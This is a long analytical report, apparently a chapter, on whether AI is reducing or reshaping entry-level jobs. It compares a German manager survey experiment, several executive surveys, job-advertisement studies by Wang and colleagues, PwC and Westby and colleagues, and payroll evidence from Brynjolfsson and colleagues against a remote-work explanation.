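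The News International's *AI is quietly wiping out entry-level jobs, experts warn* (2026) reports that one junior at Catalyst, a London advertising agency, handles five client accounts that used to need a small team. AI does the research, writes the first draft and collects the data, while the junior deals with the client. The founder, Tobias Green, calls this a "reverse Mechanical Turk", after the eighteenth-century chess machine with a person hidden inside. At Catalyst, the AI is the part the client doesn't see.

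The Catalyst junior has a broader job than anyone on the old team had. But if that team had three people, the agency would need fifteen such accounts to employ all three this way, and the article doesn't say whether its client list has grown. Green worries about training. He says that once AI takes the tedious tasks, juniors have nothing left to learn except how to instruct it.

Some companies say they are hiring more beginners because of AI. Dropbox is expanding its internship and graduate programs by 25%, and its head of personnel says young recruits are far better with AI than their older colleagues. Ravi Kumar, who runs the IT services firm Cognizant, said in 2025 that it was hiring more graduates than ever. He expects the usual staffing pyramid to become "broader and shorter", with a bigger base of graduates who become experts sooner. Lucy Beaumont of the assessment firm SHL instead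 sees pyramids turning into diamonds, with fewer people at the bottom and more in the middle.

Kumar and Beaumont may both be right about the companies they know. IT services firms sell large amounts of fairly standard work, so a graduate who can do more with AI lets them take on more contracts. An agency with a fixed set of clients has less use for the extra capacity. Dropbox's 25% is the only figure for junior recruitment among these claims, and it doesn't show how large the programs are.

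### An experiment with German managers

Rost and Stephany tested whether managers are less willing to replace juniors who do harder work. They added questions to a quarterly survey of chief executives run by ZEW, a German economic research institute. Managers at 1,435 firms answered between June and August 2026. About half the firms were in the information economy, which includes IT, media and professional services, and the rest were manufacturers. The median firm had 38 employees.

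The researchers asked each manager to imagine a lasting need for more capacity in work that entry-level employees typically do. They randomly assigned 730 managers to read about standardized, clearly structured tasks, such as maintaining data or answering recurring customer questions. The other 705 read about tasks requiring professional judgment, knowledge of the context and independent problem-solving, such as interpreting information or preparing individual recommendations. All the managers then rated, on five-point scales, how likely their firm would be to use AI instead of hiring another entry-level employee and how important it would be for a person to review the AI's output.

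Managers rated the likelihood of using AI instead of a junior at 3.2 on average for standardized tasks, just above the middle of the scale. For complex tasks, the average was 0.54 points lower, with a plausible range of about 0.41 to 0.67 for the difference. They rated the importance of human review at 4.3 on average for standardized tasks and 0.15 points higher for complex ones. A much larger increase wasn't possible because 4.3 was already close to the maximum.

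This is good evidence that managers care about what a junior does, not just her lack of experience, but weaker evidence that they would hire juniors for complex work. The question offered only AI or an entry-level employee, while a real manager can also give the work to someone senior. In the earlier worked example, that decision determined whether junior jobs survived. The company with the doubling target also showed that an employer can consider human review important without creating a job for a beginner.

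Managers who knew AI better were also more willing to use it in place of a junior. For each additional type of AI application a firm used, out of six, its manager's rating was 0.26 points higher, so two more types were associated with a difference about as large as the effect of complex tasks. This is only a correlation, because Rost and Stephany couldn't randomly assign AI use. But if using AI makes managers more confident in it, complex tasks will protect juniors less as adoption spreads.

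Before showing anyone the scenarios, the survey asked how AI would affect the firm's hiring over the next two years.

| | Expect to hire fewer | Expect no effect | Expect to hire more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry-level employees | 31% | 63% | 6% |
| Experienced employees | 25% | 65% | 10% |

Managers on balance expected to hire fewer juniors and, to a lesser extent, fewer experienced people. Rost and Stephany had predicted that AI would increase hiring of experienced people, as it should if AI complements senior workers, so the result counts somewhat against that theory. Large firms were more pessimistic, and in the information economy 43% of those with at least 100 employees expected to hire fewer juniors. The answers give only the direction of change, so a few firms planning to hire many more people could outweigh a larger number planning small cuts.

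Business conditions also affected the answers. Among firms with falling revenue that expected the fall to continue, 42% thought AI would reduce their junior hiring, compared with 29% of firms with no sustained rise or fall. Struggling firms may adopt AI to save money, or their managers may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Firms with growing revenue were more likely than those with no sustained rise or fall to expect an increase in junior hiring, and also more likely to expect a decrease.

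### What surveys of executives find

Other surveys of junior hiring report very different results. In October 2026 the consultancy Korn Ferry published one with AMS, a recruitment firm it owns. Human Resources Director's *Early-career hiring remains fundamental despite AI threat* (2026) presented the survey as a challenge to warnings like Amodei's. The table compares the survey with five others.

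| Who ran the survey | Who answered | What they said | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teneo, which advises chief executives | Chief executives worldwide | 67% say AI is increasing entry-level headcount | IBM |
| EY, an accounting and consulting firm | 240 chief executives in financial services | 60% say AI investment will maintain or increase headcount, 28% expect cuts | Axios |
| Korn Ferry and AMS | Heads of recruitment | 81% plan more early-career hiring over two years | Human Resources Director |
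| Korn Ferry, in an earlier report | Organizations | 37% plan to replace early-career roles with AI | Fore |
| The Open University, which sells courses | 1,500 British business leaders | Nearly a fifth have stopped entry-level recruitment | The News International |
| Rost and Stephany, with ZEW | 1,435 German managers | 31% expect AI to reduce entry-level hiring, 6% expect it to increase | Rost and Stephany |

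Differences in wording explain some of the disagreement. EY's 60% combines companies that expect growth with companies that expect no change. Adding up Rost and Stephany's results the same way would show that 69% of German managers expect AI to maintain or increase entry-level hiring, although five times as many expect a decrease as an increase. Korn Ferry and AMS asked about total early-career hiring, which can rise because business is good even if AI is holding it back.

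Survey results also depend on who answers. Heads of recruitment have reason to favor recruitment, and AMS makes its money from it. The German survey went to people who run their firms, and ZEW doesn't sell AI or staffing. The German firms that responded may still be unrepresentative, since only about one in eight of those contacted ended up in the sample.

About half the respondents in the Korn Ferry and AMS survey didn't know how their entry-level roles would change. If the same firms answered this question and the one about hiring, at least three in ten plan to hire more beginners without knowing how those jobs will change. The employers that have started redesigning roles ask juniors to research topics with AI and to review and interpret what it produces. This hybrid junior role is far from universal, even among employers who say they want more juniors.

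A survey can find that AI creates junior roles even while the total number of junior jobs is falling. *9 in 10 HR leaders believe AI will create new entry-level roles* (Hale, 2026) reports that 94% of human resources leaders expect new entry-level roles within five years, mostly in managing and supervising AI.

### Checking as unrecorded work

Employers seem to want people who can check AI output. IBM (2026) surveyed 1,500 heads of human resources and 8,800 employees with the research firm Oxford Economics. Of the human resources heads, 71% called the ability to supervise, validate and override AI output the workforce's most essential skill. IBM contrasts this with the 29% of employees who rank judgment as important, but these are different skills. For judgment itself, the figures are 48% of human resources heads and 29% of employees, and for critical thinking they are 57% and 49%, so the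 gap is smaller than in IBM's comparison.

The survey also found that four in five human resources heads believe AI creates "invisible" work for employees, such as validating recommendations, fixing mistakes and handling exceptions. A hybrid junior would do these tasks, but if current staff absorb them without anyone recording the time, managers have no reason to open a junior post to cover them.

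Employees who check AI's work may also be blamed for its mistakes. In the same survey, 43% of employees said they get blamed when something goes wrong with AI, and 41% of human resources heads thought staff may not feel safe challenging its output. Beginners will probably find it harder to challenge AI than most employees do, although IBM's release doesn't report their answers separately.

### The World Economic Forum and PwC

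The World Economic Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Entry-Level Work* (2026), written with PwC, asks employers to design junior jobs deliberately instead of letting them erode. It estimates that more than one in three young workers worldwide are in occupations with medium to high exposure to AI-driven changes in tasks. This estimate is not a forecast of job losses.

The report's framework has four parts: access to jobs, job design, talent pipelines and how well education matches the work. These correspond fairly closely to the four claims about hybrid roles. Progress on one part can set back another. PwC's separate study of job advertisements, which Lichtenberg covered, found that employers increasingly ask beginners for senior skills, so better job design can reduce access.

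*A framework for safeguarding and reinventing early career pathways* (Humphries, Brown and Plasschaert, 2026) draws on interviews with senior leaders and responses from more than 9,000 entry-level workers in 48 countries. Its advantage over most of the surveys above is that it includes junior workers, who know whether their work has changed. But their answers, like the workplace records, leave out graduates who were not hired.

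### Why plans are a poor guide to hiring

Companies that hire more graduates have good reason to announce it, because the news attracts applicants and favorable coverage. IBM, which sells AI tools for human resources departments, can also present itself as an example to customers. A company that recruits fewer graduates gains nothing by saying so, so named companies that are expanding are easier to find, and many of the cuts appear only in anonymous surveys such as the Open University's.

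The people who describe the plans often don't control them. IBM's survey found that 46% of organizations don't involve the head of human resources when they set their AI strategy. A human resources chief may intend to hire more juniors and then lose the budget to a finance chief who wants the savings. LaMoreaux acknowledged the problem when she told her counterparts at other companies that they were responsible for making the case for entry-level hires.

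Plans to cut jobs are unreliable too. People Matters cites a survey by Orgvue, a maker of workforce planning software, in which 39% of business leaders had made people redundant because of AI. More than half of those leaders later thought it was a mistake. In a survey by the recruitment firm Robert Half, 32% of US hiring managers said they had eliminated roles because of AI and then rehired for the same or similar ones. Commonwealth Bank of Australia reinstated jobs after an AI voice assistant struggled with customer demand.

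Such reversals don't necessarily help beginners. Ford brought back hundreds of engineers to fix quality problems that automation couldn't solve, and rehired engineers already know the work.

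## What job advertisements ask of entry-level applicants

An employer who advertises a junior job has done more towards hiring than one who only reports hiring plans in a survey. Advertisements also record what employers want from applicants, and researchers have hundreds of millions of them to study. Most of the main studies get their advertisements from the same company, Lightcast, so conflicting results are often due to different counting methods.

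### From advertisement to data

Lightcast collects advertisements from company career pages, job boards and sites that combine listings. It assigns each one an occupation, an industry and a location, and picks out the skills and years of experience the employer wants.

Researchers define a junior job in different ways. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, use Lightcast's labels, which mark an advertisement as junior or senior only if it is clearly worded as such. Of their 9.4 million advertisements, 7% were junior, 6% were senior and the other 87% were "intermediate", meaning they had no such wording. PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) counts any job that asks for up to two years' experience as early-career. Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026), in *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work*, set the limit at three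 years. An advertisement for a "software engineer" with two years' experience is therefore intermediate in the first study and junior in the other two.

The number of job advertisements can differ from the number of hires, because a bank can recruit thirty analysts through one listing or post a listing and recruit nobody. Companies also find many beginners through campus visits and internships. Advertisements don't show what people do in the job either, since they describe the person the employer hopes to find. The wording is sometimes copied from the previous year or, as at IBM, chosen partly to win over the company's own managers.

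Employers also ask for more experience and skills when jobs are scarce and relax their demands when workers are scarce, according to earlier research cited by Westby and colleagues. Hiring has slowed since 2022, so employers might have become choosier about beginners even without AI.

### Rating the tasks in 9.4 million advertisements

Wang and colleagues examined whether employers were changing which jobs they advertised or what those jobs involved. They sampled 5% of US job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025, separately within each combination of occupation, industry and seniority. They used one language model to list three to ten tasks from each advertisement, and a second to classify whether AI could halve the time each task takes without lowering the quality of the work.

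A task scores 1 if an ordinary AI tool could do it, 0.5 if the tool would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. Tasks that require specialized skills count double. Suppose a junior marketing job involves writing product descriptions (specialized, 1), updating customer records (specialized, 0.5) and greeting visitors (not specialized, 0). Its exposure is (2 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 0) / 5 = 0.6. The same models rated every year's advertisements, so a change in the average reflects changes in the jobs or the wording of the advertisements rather than improvements in AI.

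Advertisements for senior roles had the highest average exposure to AI, at 0.58, compared with 0.43 for junior roles. This goes against the common assumption that AI mainly affects junior tasks, although a senior lawyer who drafts memos twice as fast is still responsible for them.

Average exposure in junior advertisements fell from 0.435 before ChatGPT's release to 0.419 afterward. This change is small. If every junior advertisement listed ten equally important tasks, it would equal one in six advertisements replacing a fully exposed task with one that AI can't speed up. The fall also wasn't steady. Across all advertisements, exposure was 0.018 below its 2021 level in the third quarter of 2023, only 0.006 below a year later, and 0.020 below by the second quarter of 2025, while AI improved throughout that period.

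### Jobs moved and jobs rewritten

Wang and colleagues split the change in exposure into three parts. A made-up labor market with two jobs shows how this works.

| Job | Share of advertisements in 2021 | Exposure in 2021 | Share later | Exposure later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copywriter | 50% | 0.8 | 40% | 0.7 |
| Event coordinator | 50% | 0.2 | 60% | 0.2 |

Average exposure falls from 0.50 to 0.40. If only the shares had changed, it would have fallen to 0.44, so moving hiring between jobs lowers it by 0.06. If employers had only rewritten the copywriter's tasks, it would have fallen to 0.45, so rewriting lowers it by 0.05. Those add up to 0.11, which is 0.01 more than the actual fall. The difference is the interaction between the two changes, because rewriting lowers the average by less when there are fewer copywriter jobs.

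Wang and colleagues compare the three parts by size, ignoring their signs. In the example, the sizes add up to 0.12, of which shifts in hiring make up 50%, rewriting 42% and the interaction 8%. The actual results since the third quarter of 2023 are similar for all advertisements combined, but not for junior ones.

| Advertisements | Hiring moved between jobs | Tasks rewritten within jobs | Interaction |
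|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52% | 39.5% | 8.5% |
| Junior | 60% | 18% | 22% |
| Intermediate | 48% | 45% | 7% |
| Senior | 71% | 24% | 5% |

Rewriting by itself makes up 18% of the junior figure, the lowest share of any group. It should make up a large part if employers were mainly reshaping entry-level jobs. The interaction also involves rewriting, and for juniors it mostly lowered exposure, because employers advertised more of the junior jobs that were becoming less exposed and fewer of those that were becoming more exposed. Even counting all of the interaction, rewriting played a part in only 40% of the movement. The other 60% came from employers advertising different junior jobs, in less exposed occupations and industries.

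Interest rates could explain some of that shift, because finance, information and professional services are highly exposed to AI and sensitive to borrowing costs. When Wang and colleagues compared jobs within the same industry, the part due to moved hiring shrank somewhat but didn't disappear, while the part due to rewriting barely changed. This makes interest rates a less likely explanation for the rewriting but doesn't show that AI caused it.

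A job can lose AI-exposed work without becoming a job supervising AI. If a retailer stops asking a junior analyst to write weekly sales reports and asks her to visit stores instead, the job's exposure falls, but she may never use an AI tool. If the retailer instead asks her to check reports that AI has written, the exposure score may not change, because the second model could also classify checking as a task that AI can do in half the time. The study could therefore miss a shift toward hybrid junior roles. IBM's junior developers, who now spend time with clients, are a better example of falling exposure than a junior who directs agents all day.

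### PwC's seniorized jobs

PwC studied the skills employers ask for rather than the tasks jobs involve. The Barometer covers more than a billion job advertisements in 27 countries and territories, but its analysis of seniorization in entry-level jobs covers only the United States. PwC's press release, *AI reshapes global labour market into two distinct paths, rewarding human skills* (2026), gives the sample as 2.4 million of these jobs.

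In the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI, PwC classes 52% of the skills new to entry-level advertisements as traditionally senior, such as strategic decision-making, managing people and mentoring. The figure is 7% in the least exposed quarter. PwC counts a skill as new to an occupation if entry-level advertisements mentioned it more than ten times in 2025 and no more than five times in 2019. It counts a new skill as traditionally senior if, in 2019, advertisements for experienced staff in similarly exposed jobs mentioned it more than 50 times and entry-level ones mentioned it no more than five times.

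PwC concludes that the entry-level jobs most exposed to AI are seven times more likely to require senior skills. But the figures behind this comparison, 52% and 7%, are shares of a list of skills, not of jobs, and PwC counts each skill once regardless of how many employers want it. In an occupation with 20,000 entry-level advertisements, mentoring could go from five mentions to eleven and count as new, even though 99.9% of the advertisements still wouldn't mention it. The figures show that employers are asking for a wider range of skills, but they don't measure how often a beginner will see senior skills in an advertisement.

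In the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI, advertisements for seniorized jobs have risen 35% since 2019, while those for other entry-level jobs have fallen 10%. PwC's press release can be misread to mean that AI-exposed junior jobs grew while less exposed ones shrank.

PwC doesn't publish the number of advertisements in either group, so the percentages alone don't show whether junior jobs increased. In its web summary, *Two futures for jobs in an AI era* (2026), PwC says that early-career postings as a whole "have flatlined" in highly exposed sectors. If the US total was the same in 2025 as in 2019, the two growth rates imply that seniorized jobs went from 22% of the total to 30%. For every 1,000 advertisements, 78 more would be for seniorized jobs and 78 fewer for traditional ones. Early-career advertisements kept growing in less exposed occupations, so beginners in the exposed ones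 did worse by comparison. PwC cautions that AI may not be the cause.

The 35% may also partly result from how PwC defined seniorized jobs. An occupation can more easily reach ten mentions of a skill if its total number of advertisements is growing. Suppose one in every 1,000 entry-level advertisements in two occupations asks for stakeholder management in 2025. The first occupation has grown from 8,000 advertisements to 12,000, so it has 12 mentions and the skill counts as new. The second has shrunk from 12,000 to 8,000, so it has eight mentions, too few for the skill to count. Only the first would look seniorized, though employers in both ask for the skill at the same rate. Growing occupations would then tend to be classed as seniorized even if seniorization had nothing to do with their growth.

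PwC could settle this by publishing the counts and using percentages instead of fixed numbers of mentions. The Barometer advises companies to redesign early careers and invest in AI agents, and PwC sells consulting on both.

### Junior software jobs

Westby and colleagues compared US advertisements for software developers in the year before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with those in the year after. Advertisements for both juniors and seniors fell, but those for juniors fell 14–15% more.

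To check whether this was part of a wider technology slump, the study made the same comparison in other computing and mathematical occupations, and found that the fall in junior software jobs was 11–13% larger. Mechanical engineers, whose work is less exposed to AI, saw no clear change. The fall was also larger at big employers, which tend to adopt new technology sooner.

Westby and colleagues also found that the average experience employers asked for rose by about four months, from 5.30 years to 5.64. Almost all of the increase came from employers asking for more experience under the same job titles, rather than advertising more jobs with senior titles.

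Rising experience requirements may also explain part of the fall in junior jobs. Suppose employers post 1,000 software jobs, of which 400 ask for up to three years' experience and 600 ask for more. If they raise the requirement from three years to four in 36 of the junior advertisements, the ratio of junior to senior jobs falls by 14%. The total number of jobs hasn't changed, but a graduate with three years' experience no longer qualifies for those 36, and one with none needs an extra year to qualify.

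The change in skills is harder to interpret. For each skill, Westby and colleagues compared the share of advertisements requesting it that were for juniors with the share expected from the previous year's trend. Junior roles made up 16.7% of the advertisements requesting problem-solving in November 2023, compared with an expected 13.1%. For attention to detail, the junior share was about two percentage points higher than expected. Both skills would be useful for checking an agent's work, but they were also useful to programmers before AI. Interpersonal communication had by far the largest difference, at 21 points, but only because the trend predicted a junior share of 0%.

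Knowing how to build AI didn't protect juniors from falling demand. Between October 2022 and October 2024, junior advertisements asking for skills such as machine learning fell by 46%, from 1,915 to 1,029, while senior ones fell by 9%. (The paper gives the junior fall as 86.1%, which comes from dividing by the later number.) The skills counted are mostly for developing AI systems, so the figures are a poor measure of demand for juniors who can direct a coding agent.

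The timing also makes it unclear whether AI was the cause. Junior jobs fell behind almost as soon as ChatGPT came out, when few companies could have reorganized their work around it. Westby and colleagues argue that employers can edit an advertisement much faster than they can reorganize a team. That's plausible, but employers would still have had to expect a large effect from a chatbot they had barely tried.

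### Did junior jobs fall more than senior ones?

Other researchers who looked beyond software reached different conclusions. *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics, found no clear difference between junior and senior advertisements in occupations highly exposed to AI. Advertisements for these occupations fell relative to others, but the fall began before ChatGPT and leveled off after 2023. If AI were steadily replacing people, the gap should have kept growing.

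*Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand* (Cerina, Nobili and Rosso, 2026) found a larger fall for juniors in exposed occupations. But the gap opened in 2021–22, during the recovery from the pandemic, and ChatGPT's release did not visibly change it. Differences in how suitable jobs were for remote work explained the gap that a simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed to ChatGPT. The findings of a World Bank paper by Liu, Wang and Yu are closer to those of Westby and colleagues. It used 285 million US advertisements and found a 12% relative fall in the occupations where AI can most easily replace people, with especially large losses at entry level.

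Different definitions of a junior job probably explain some of this disagreement. The New York Fed used Lightcast's labels, which may not change if an employer keeps the title "software engineer" but asks for four years' experience instead of two. In Westby and colleagues' data, that advertisement moves from junior to senior. The New York Fed's method could therefore miss the most common kind of change that Westby and colleagues found. The studies also cover different occupations and years, so definitions can't be the whole explanation.

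Two broader studies are reassuring about jobs overall but don't separate juniors from seniors. *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* (Liu and Webber, 2026) found no fall in total advertisements at US firms or industries that use more AI. In Asia, the International Monetary Fund examined about 40 million advertisements from 19 economies. *IMF 아시아 AI 일자리 보고서* (Lee, 2026) reports that advertisements for occupations highly exposed to AI fell by nearly 10% relative to less exposed ones, then stopped falling even as AI advanced from handling hour-long tasks to day-long ones. In *AI reshapes global labor market, opens new paths to entrepreneurship* (Liu, 2026), Divya Kirti, an economist at the fund, said that employers still want people in these jobs but now want them to do more with AI.

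### Better first jobs or harder ones to get

On a hopeful reading, seniorization gives beginners more interesting jobs. AI does the routine work, and a 22-year-old can deal with clients and make decisions that she would once have waited five years for. Alternatively, employers may still call these jobs entry-level but want applicants who have already held an entry-level job.

PwC's figures better fit the hopeful reading, that entry-level work is being reshaped rather than removed. Every job in its entry-level sample asks for no more than two years' experience, so many beginners can apply, at least on paper. But if an employer raises the requirement to three years, the job drops out of the sample. PwC can therefore count jobs that began asking for senior skills while staying open to beginners, but not jobs that closed to them.

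Westby and colleagues could observe that second group, and in software the less hopeful reading has more support. Employers asked for four more months of experience under the same titles, a requirement beginners can't meet by learning faster. The increase is modest, though, and employers often hire people who don't meet every requirement. It may also be temporary if it reflects a weak job market. If AI has permanently changed the junior developer's role, the requirement should stay high even when hiring picks up.

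In other occupations, the answer may depend on which tasks AI takes over. PwC sorted occupations by this, much as Autor and Thompson did. By its count, AI is taking the easier tasks in occupations that make up 22% of advertised jobs and the harder tasks in occupations that make up 52%. The second group should become easier for beginners to enter, but its advertisements rose only 17% between 2018 and 2025, compared with 39% in the first group. Its advertised salaries also rose less, by 26% since 2021 compared with 37%. Autor and Thompson found that occupations losing their easier tasks tended to pay more but employ fewer people, whereas PwC found that both pay and advertisements grew faster in these occupations. The two results may not conflict, because advertisements also rise when employers have to replace more people who leave. PwC's figures cover all levels of experience, so they don't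 show whether beginners got any of the better-paid jobs.

Starting pay would help distinguish the two readings. If seniorized jobs are more valuable to employers, their advertised salaries should rise faster than those of other entry-level jobs, but if employers are asking for more only because they have plenty of applicants, they don't need to pay more. PwC has salary data but hasn't published this comparison. Hiring records would help too, because an employer who advertises for leadership and strategic thinking may still hire a new graduate.

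## Payroll and hiring records of young workers

Payroll and hiring records show whom employers took on, which makes them the best evidence on whether the number of entry-level posts has fallen. They list ages, job titles and salaries but not tasks, so they can't show whether a junior's work has changed. They also cover years when interest rates rose, technology firms stopped overhiring and remote work became normal, so researchers disagree about how much of the change in entry-level hiring is due to AI.

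### Young workers on ADP's payrolls

The best-known figures come from ADP, which runs payrolls for US employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used ADP's records of 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by theoretical AI exposure and divided them into fifths.

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment grew by 6% across all occupations and by 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, it fell by 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than it would have been if it had grown at the same rate as in the other occupations (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

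The 19% is a shortfall relative to other young workers, not the share of young people's jobs that disappeared. Employment of 22–25-year-olds at these firms fell by 11% in exposed occupations, which employed 57% of the age group at the start, and rose by 10% in the others, so their total employment fell by only 2%.

Earlier versions of the paper reported a decline of 13% and then 16%, but those figures came from a regression that adjusted for events at each firm. By the simpler measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025 and has widened since.

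ADP supplied the data and helps fund the Stanford laboratory behind the study. Its records are also an imperfect measure of entry-level jobs, because they count workers by age. The group of young workers includes a 25-year-old with four years' experience but leaves out a 30-year-old starting her first office job.

### Fewer hires rather than more departures

The number of young people in an occupation can fall because employers hire fewer of them or because more of them leave. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap came from hiring. Departures have become rarer at every age since 2022, and among young people they fell at least as much in the occupations most exposed to AI as in the least exposed.

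A general hiring slowdown could produce much the same pattern even without AI, because an age group shrinks quickly unless recruits replace the people who age out of it. Suppose a bank employs 400 analysts aged 22 to 25, and each year 100 of them turn 26 and join its 2,000 older analysts, of whom 200 leave each year. It normally hires 100 graduates and 100 experienced people a year, which keeps both groups the same size. If it cuts both kinds of hiring by 20%, after a year it has 5% fewer young analysts but only 1% fewer older ones.

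According to Wang and colleagues, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue that some estimates of lost entry-level jobs may reflect this kind of effect. They found that job advertisements for junior and senior roles in occupations highly exposed to AI fell roughly in parallel. A general slowdown could also hurt exposed occupations more because more of their workers start at 22 or later, after college.

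Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap also appears in jobs that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21, where people in exposed and less exposed jobs start work at more similar ages. A slowdown is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, though it probably makes the problem worse.

### Automation use, complementary use and pay

If AI is reducing young workers' employment, the effect should be largest in occupations where people use it to automate tasks. To test this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's Economic Index, in which Claude classifies conversations as automation or complementary use. In occupations where automation use was one standard deviation higher, employment of 22–25-year-olds grew by about 10 percentage points less. The difference was about 4 points for ages 26 to 30 and under 2 points for older groups.

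Complementary use had no clear relationship with young people's employment. In the March 2025 release of the index, the occupations with the most complementary use had some of the fastest growth in young workers, but the pattern was mixed in later releases. Workers in their forties did slightly better where complementary use was common, in both the early and later data.

The link with automation is the study's best evidence that AI is involved, because it isn't obvious why higher interest rates or remote work would hurt young people mainly in occupations where people hand tasks to a chatbot. The evidence is less encouraging for hybrid junior roles, because although young people's employment has held up where AI mostly helps people, these figures don't show that AI increased it.

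The payroll data also give some evidence on whether the remaining junior jobs pay better, which PwC's data on job advertisements left open. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no obvious relationship between AI exposure and growth in real starting pay among young people starting new jobs. This counts somewhat against the idea that AI has made beginners in exposed jobs much more valuable. Young workers in exposed jobs have so far become fewer without an obvious pay gain like the one Autor and Thompson found for accounting clerks, whose numbers also fell. However, the data cover only base salaries, not bonuses or shares, and employers tend to change pay slowly.

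Other data suggest that pay may even have fallen. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) summarizes a study by Azar and colleagues (2025), who used résumés and job advertisements to estimate that junior starting pay fell by 6.3% at exposed firms.

### Interest rates, education and the pandemic

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘It’s not going away’* that critics of the first version blamed interest rates, overhiring by technology firms, remote work or the pandemic. Brynjolfsson told him, "Whatever it is, it's not going away," and said that the effect had persisted through every update.

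Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations by comparing the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. The table gives the gap in employment growth between the two groups for workers aged 22 to 25 at firms in the data since 2018.

| Adjusted for | Gap (percentage points) | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
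| Remote work | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

Accounting for interest rates barely changes the gap, and neither does dropping technology firms or computing occupations. The occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, tend to be the least exposed to AI. But the measure of sensitivity comes from pre-2020 data and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 rate rises affected office jobs.

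Adjusting for education matters much more, halving the gap, and with all three controls the remaining difference could be due to chance. The most exposed occupations employ many graduates, while no occupation in the least exposed fifth has a workforce with more than 35% graduates. Without the adjustment, the comparison is partly between software developers and roofers, who differ in many ways besides their exposure to AI.

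It's hard to know whether adjusting for education removes a distortion or part of AI's effect. If the pandemic disrupted students' education, graduates might be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, and the smaller, adjusted estimate would be better. But AI may be especially good at work that relies on what people learn from textbooks, in which case the adjustment understates AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates as the ends of a range.

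In occupations where more than 70% of workers had degrees, young people's employment fell overall, with little difference between occupations more and less exposed to AI. Where fewer than 30% had degrees, it fell in the most exposed occupations and grew in the least exposed. A decline in the quality of college education can't easily explain the losses among workers who mostly didn't go to college.

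Employment in exposed occupations was also following a different trend before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. During the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, peaking in mid-2020. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall, roughly complete by November 2022, only reversed the pandemic rise. The other 17 points took relative employment below its 2018 and 2019 levels.

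The fall continued for more than three years, including a period when interest rates were dropping. If the end of the pandemic boom fully explained it, the fall should have stopped once the boom had reversed. Its persistence points to a lasting change that affects young workers in particular, and AI is only one possible cause.

### Remote work

Remote work is the most serious rival explanation, because it arrived shortly before generative AI and affected mostly the same occupations. When Lambert and Schindler ranked occupations by suitability for remote work and by AI exposure, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.77. Software developers and management consultants are near the top of both, and electricians and janitors are near the bottom.

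Remote work could reduce junior hiring because beginners are harder to supervise and teach from a distance. In Lambert and Schindler's model, the value of a junior to her employer is

(m + λ × S) / (r + λ + d)

where m is what she adds each year after subtracting her pay and the senior time she takes up, λ is the yearly rate at which juniors become seniors, S is the value of a senior to the firm, r is the interest rate and d is the rate at which juniors leave.

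Suppose a junior costs the firm $20,000 a year more than she brings in, a senior is worth $150,000, the interest rate is 5%, and juniors leave at a rate of 20% a year. If juniors become seniors at a rate of 25% a year, hiring a junior is worth $35,000. If remote work slows that rate to 15%, the value drops to about $6,000. If supervising her remotely also costs an extra $5,000 a year, the firm loses money by hiring her. A modest change in how quickly juniors learn can therefore have a large effect on hiring, and AI that teaches juniors badly could reduce hiring in the same way.

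Lambert and Schindler examined whether AI exposure or remote work better explained the fall in juniors' share of new hires. They used records of 243 million new hires, mostly from online résumés, and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. When they considered AI exposure alone, juniors' share had fallen by about 5 percentage points more by 2025 in highly exposed occupations than in those with low exposure. They found a gap of about the same size when they considered remote work alone. When they considered both together, the remote work effect remained, while the AI effect shrank sharply and was often too small to distinguish from zero.

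They also looked at where employers had adopted remote work. Among firms and regions with similar mixes of occupations, those that advertised more remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 hired a smaller share of juniors from 2023 to 2025. The timing also fits the remote-work explanation. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the economist David Deming points out that junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, months before ChatGPT.

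Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that, in their own data, adjusting for Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work reduces the gap only from 18 points to 15. They also find the gap among workers who can't easily do their jobs from home, such as bank tellers and receptionists. When they copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a fall in juniors' share of new hires.

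The two teams may disagree because they count different people. One uses ADP's records, which come from employers, and identifies young workers by age, while the other uses résumés that people post themselves and defines juniors partly by the job they take. Their main measures also differ. If a bank halves its hiring at every level, the junior share of new hires stays the same while the number of young workers on its payroll drops.

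Even with better data, it might be impossible to measure how much each cause contributed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that firms with remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI. A manager who has written down a junior's tasks so that the junior can do them from home has also done much of the preparation for giving them to an AI agent.

The University of Warwick, where Lambert works, calls remote work a much more manageable problem than widespread displacement by AI, since firms can redesign hybrid work around training and mentoring (*New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring*).

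### National surveys and other countries

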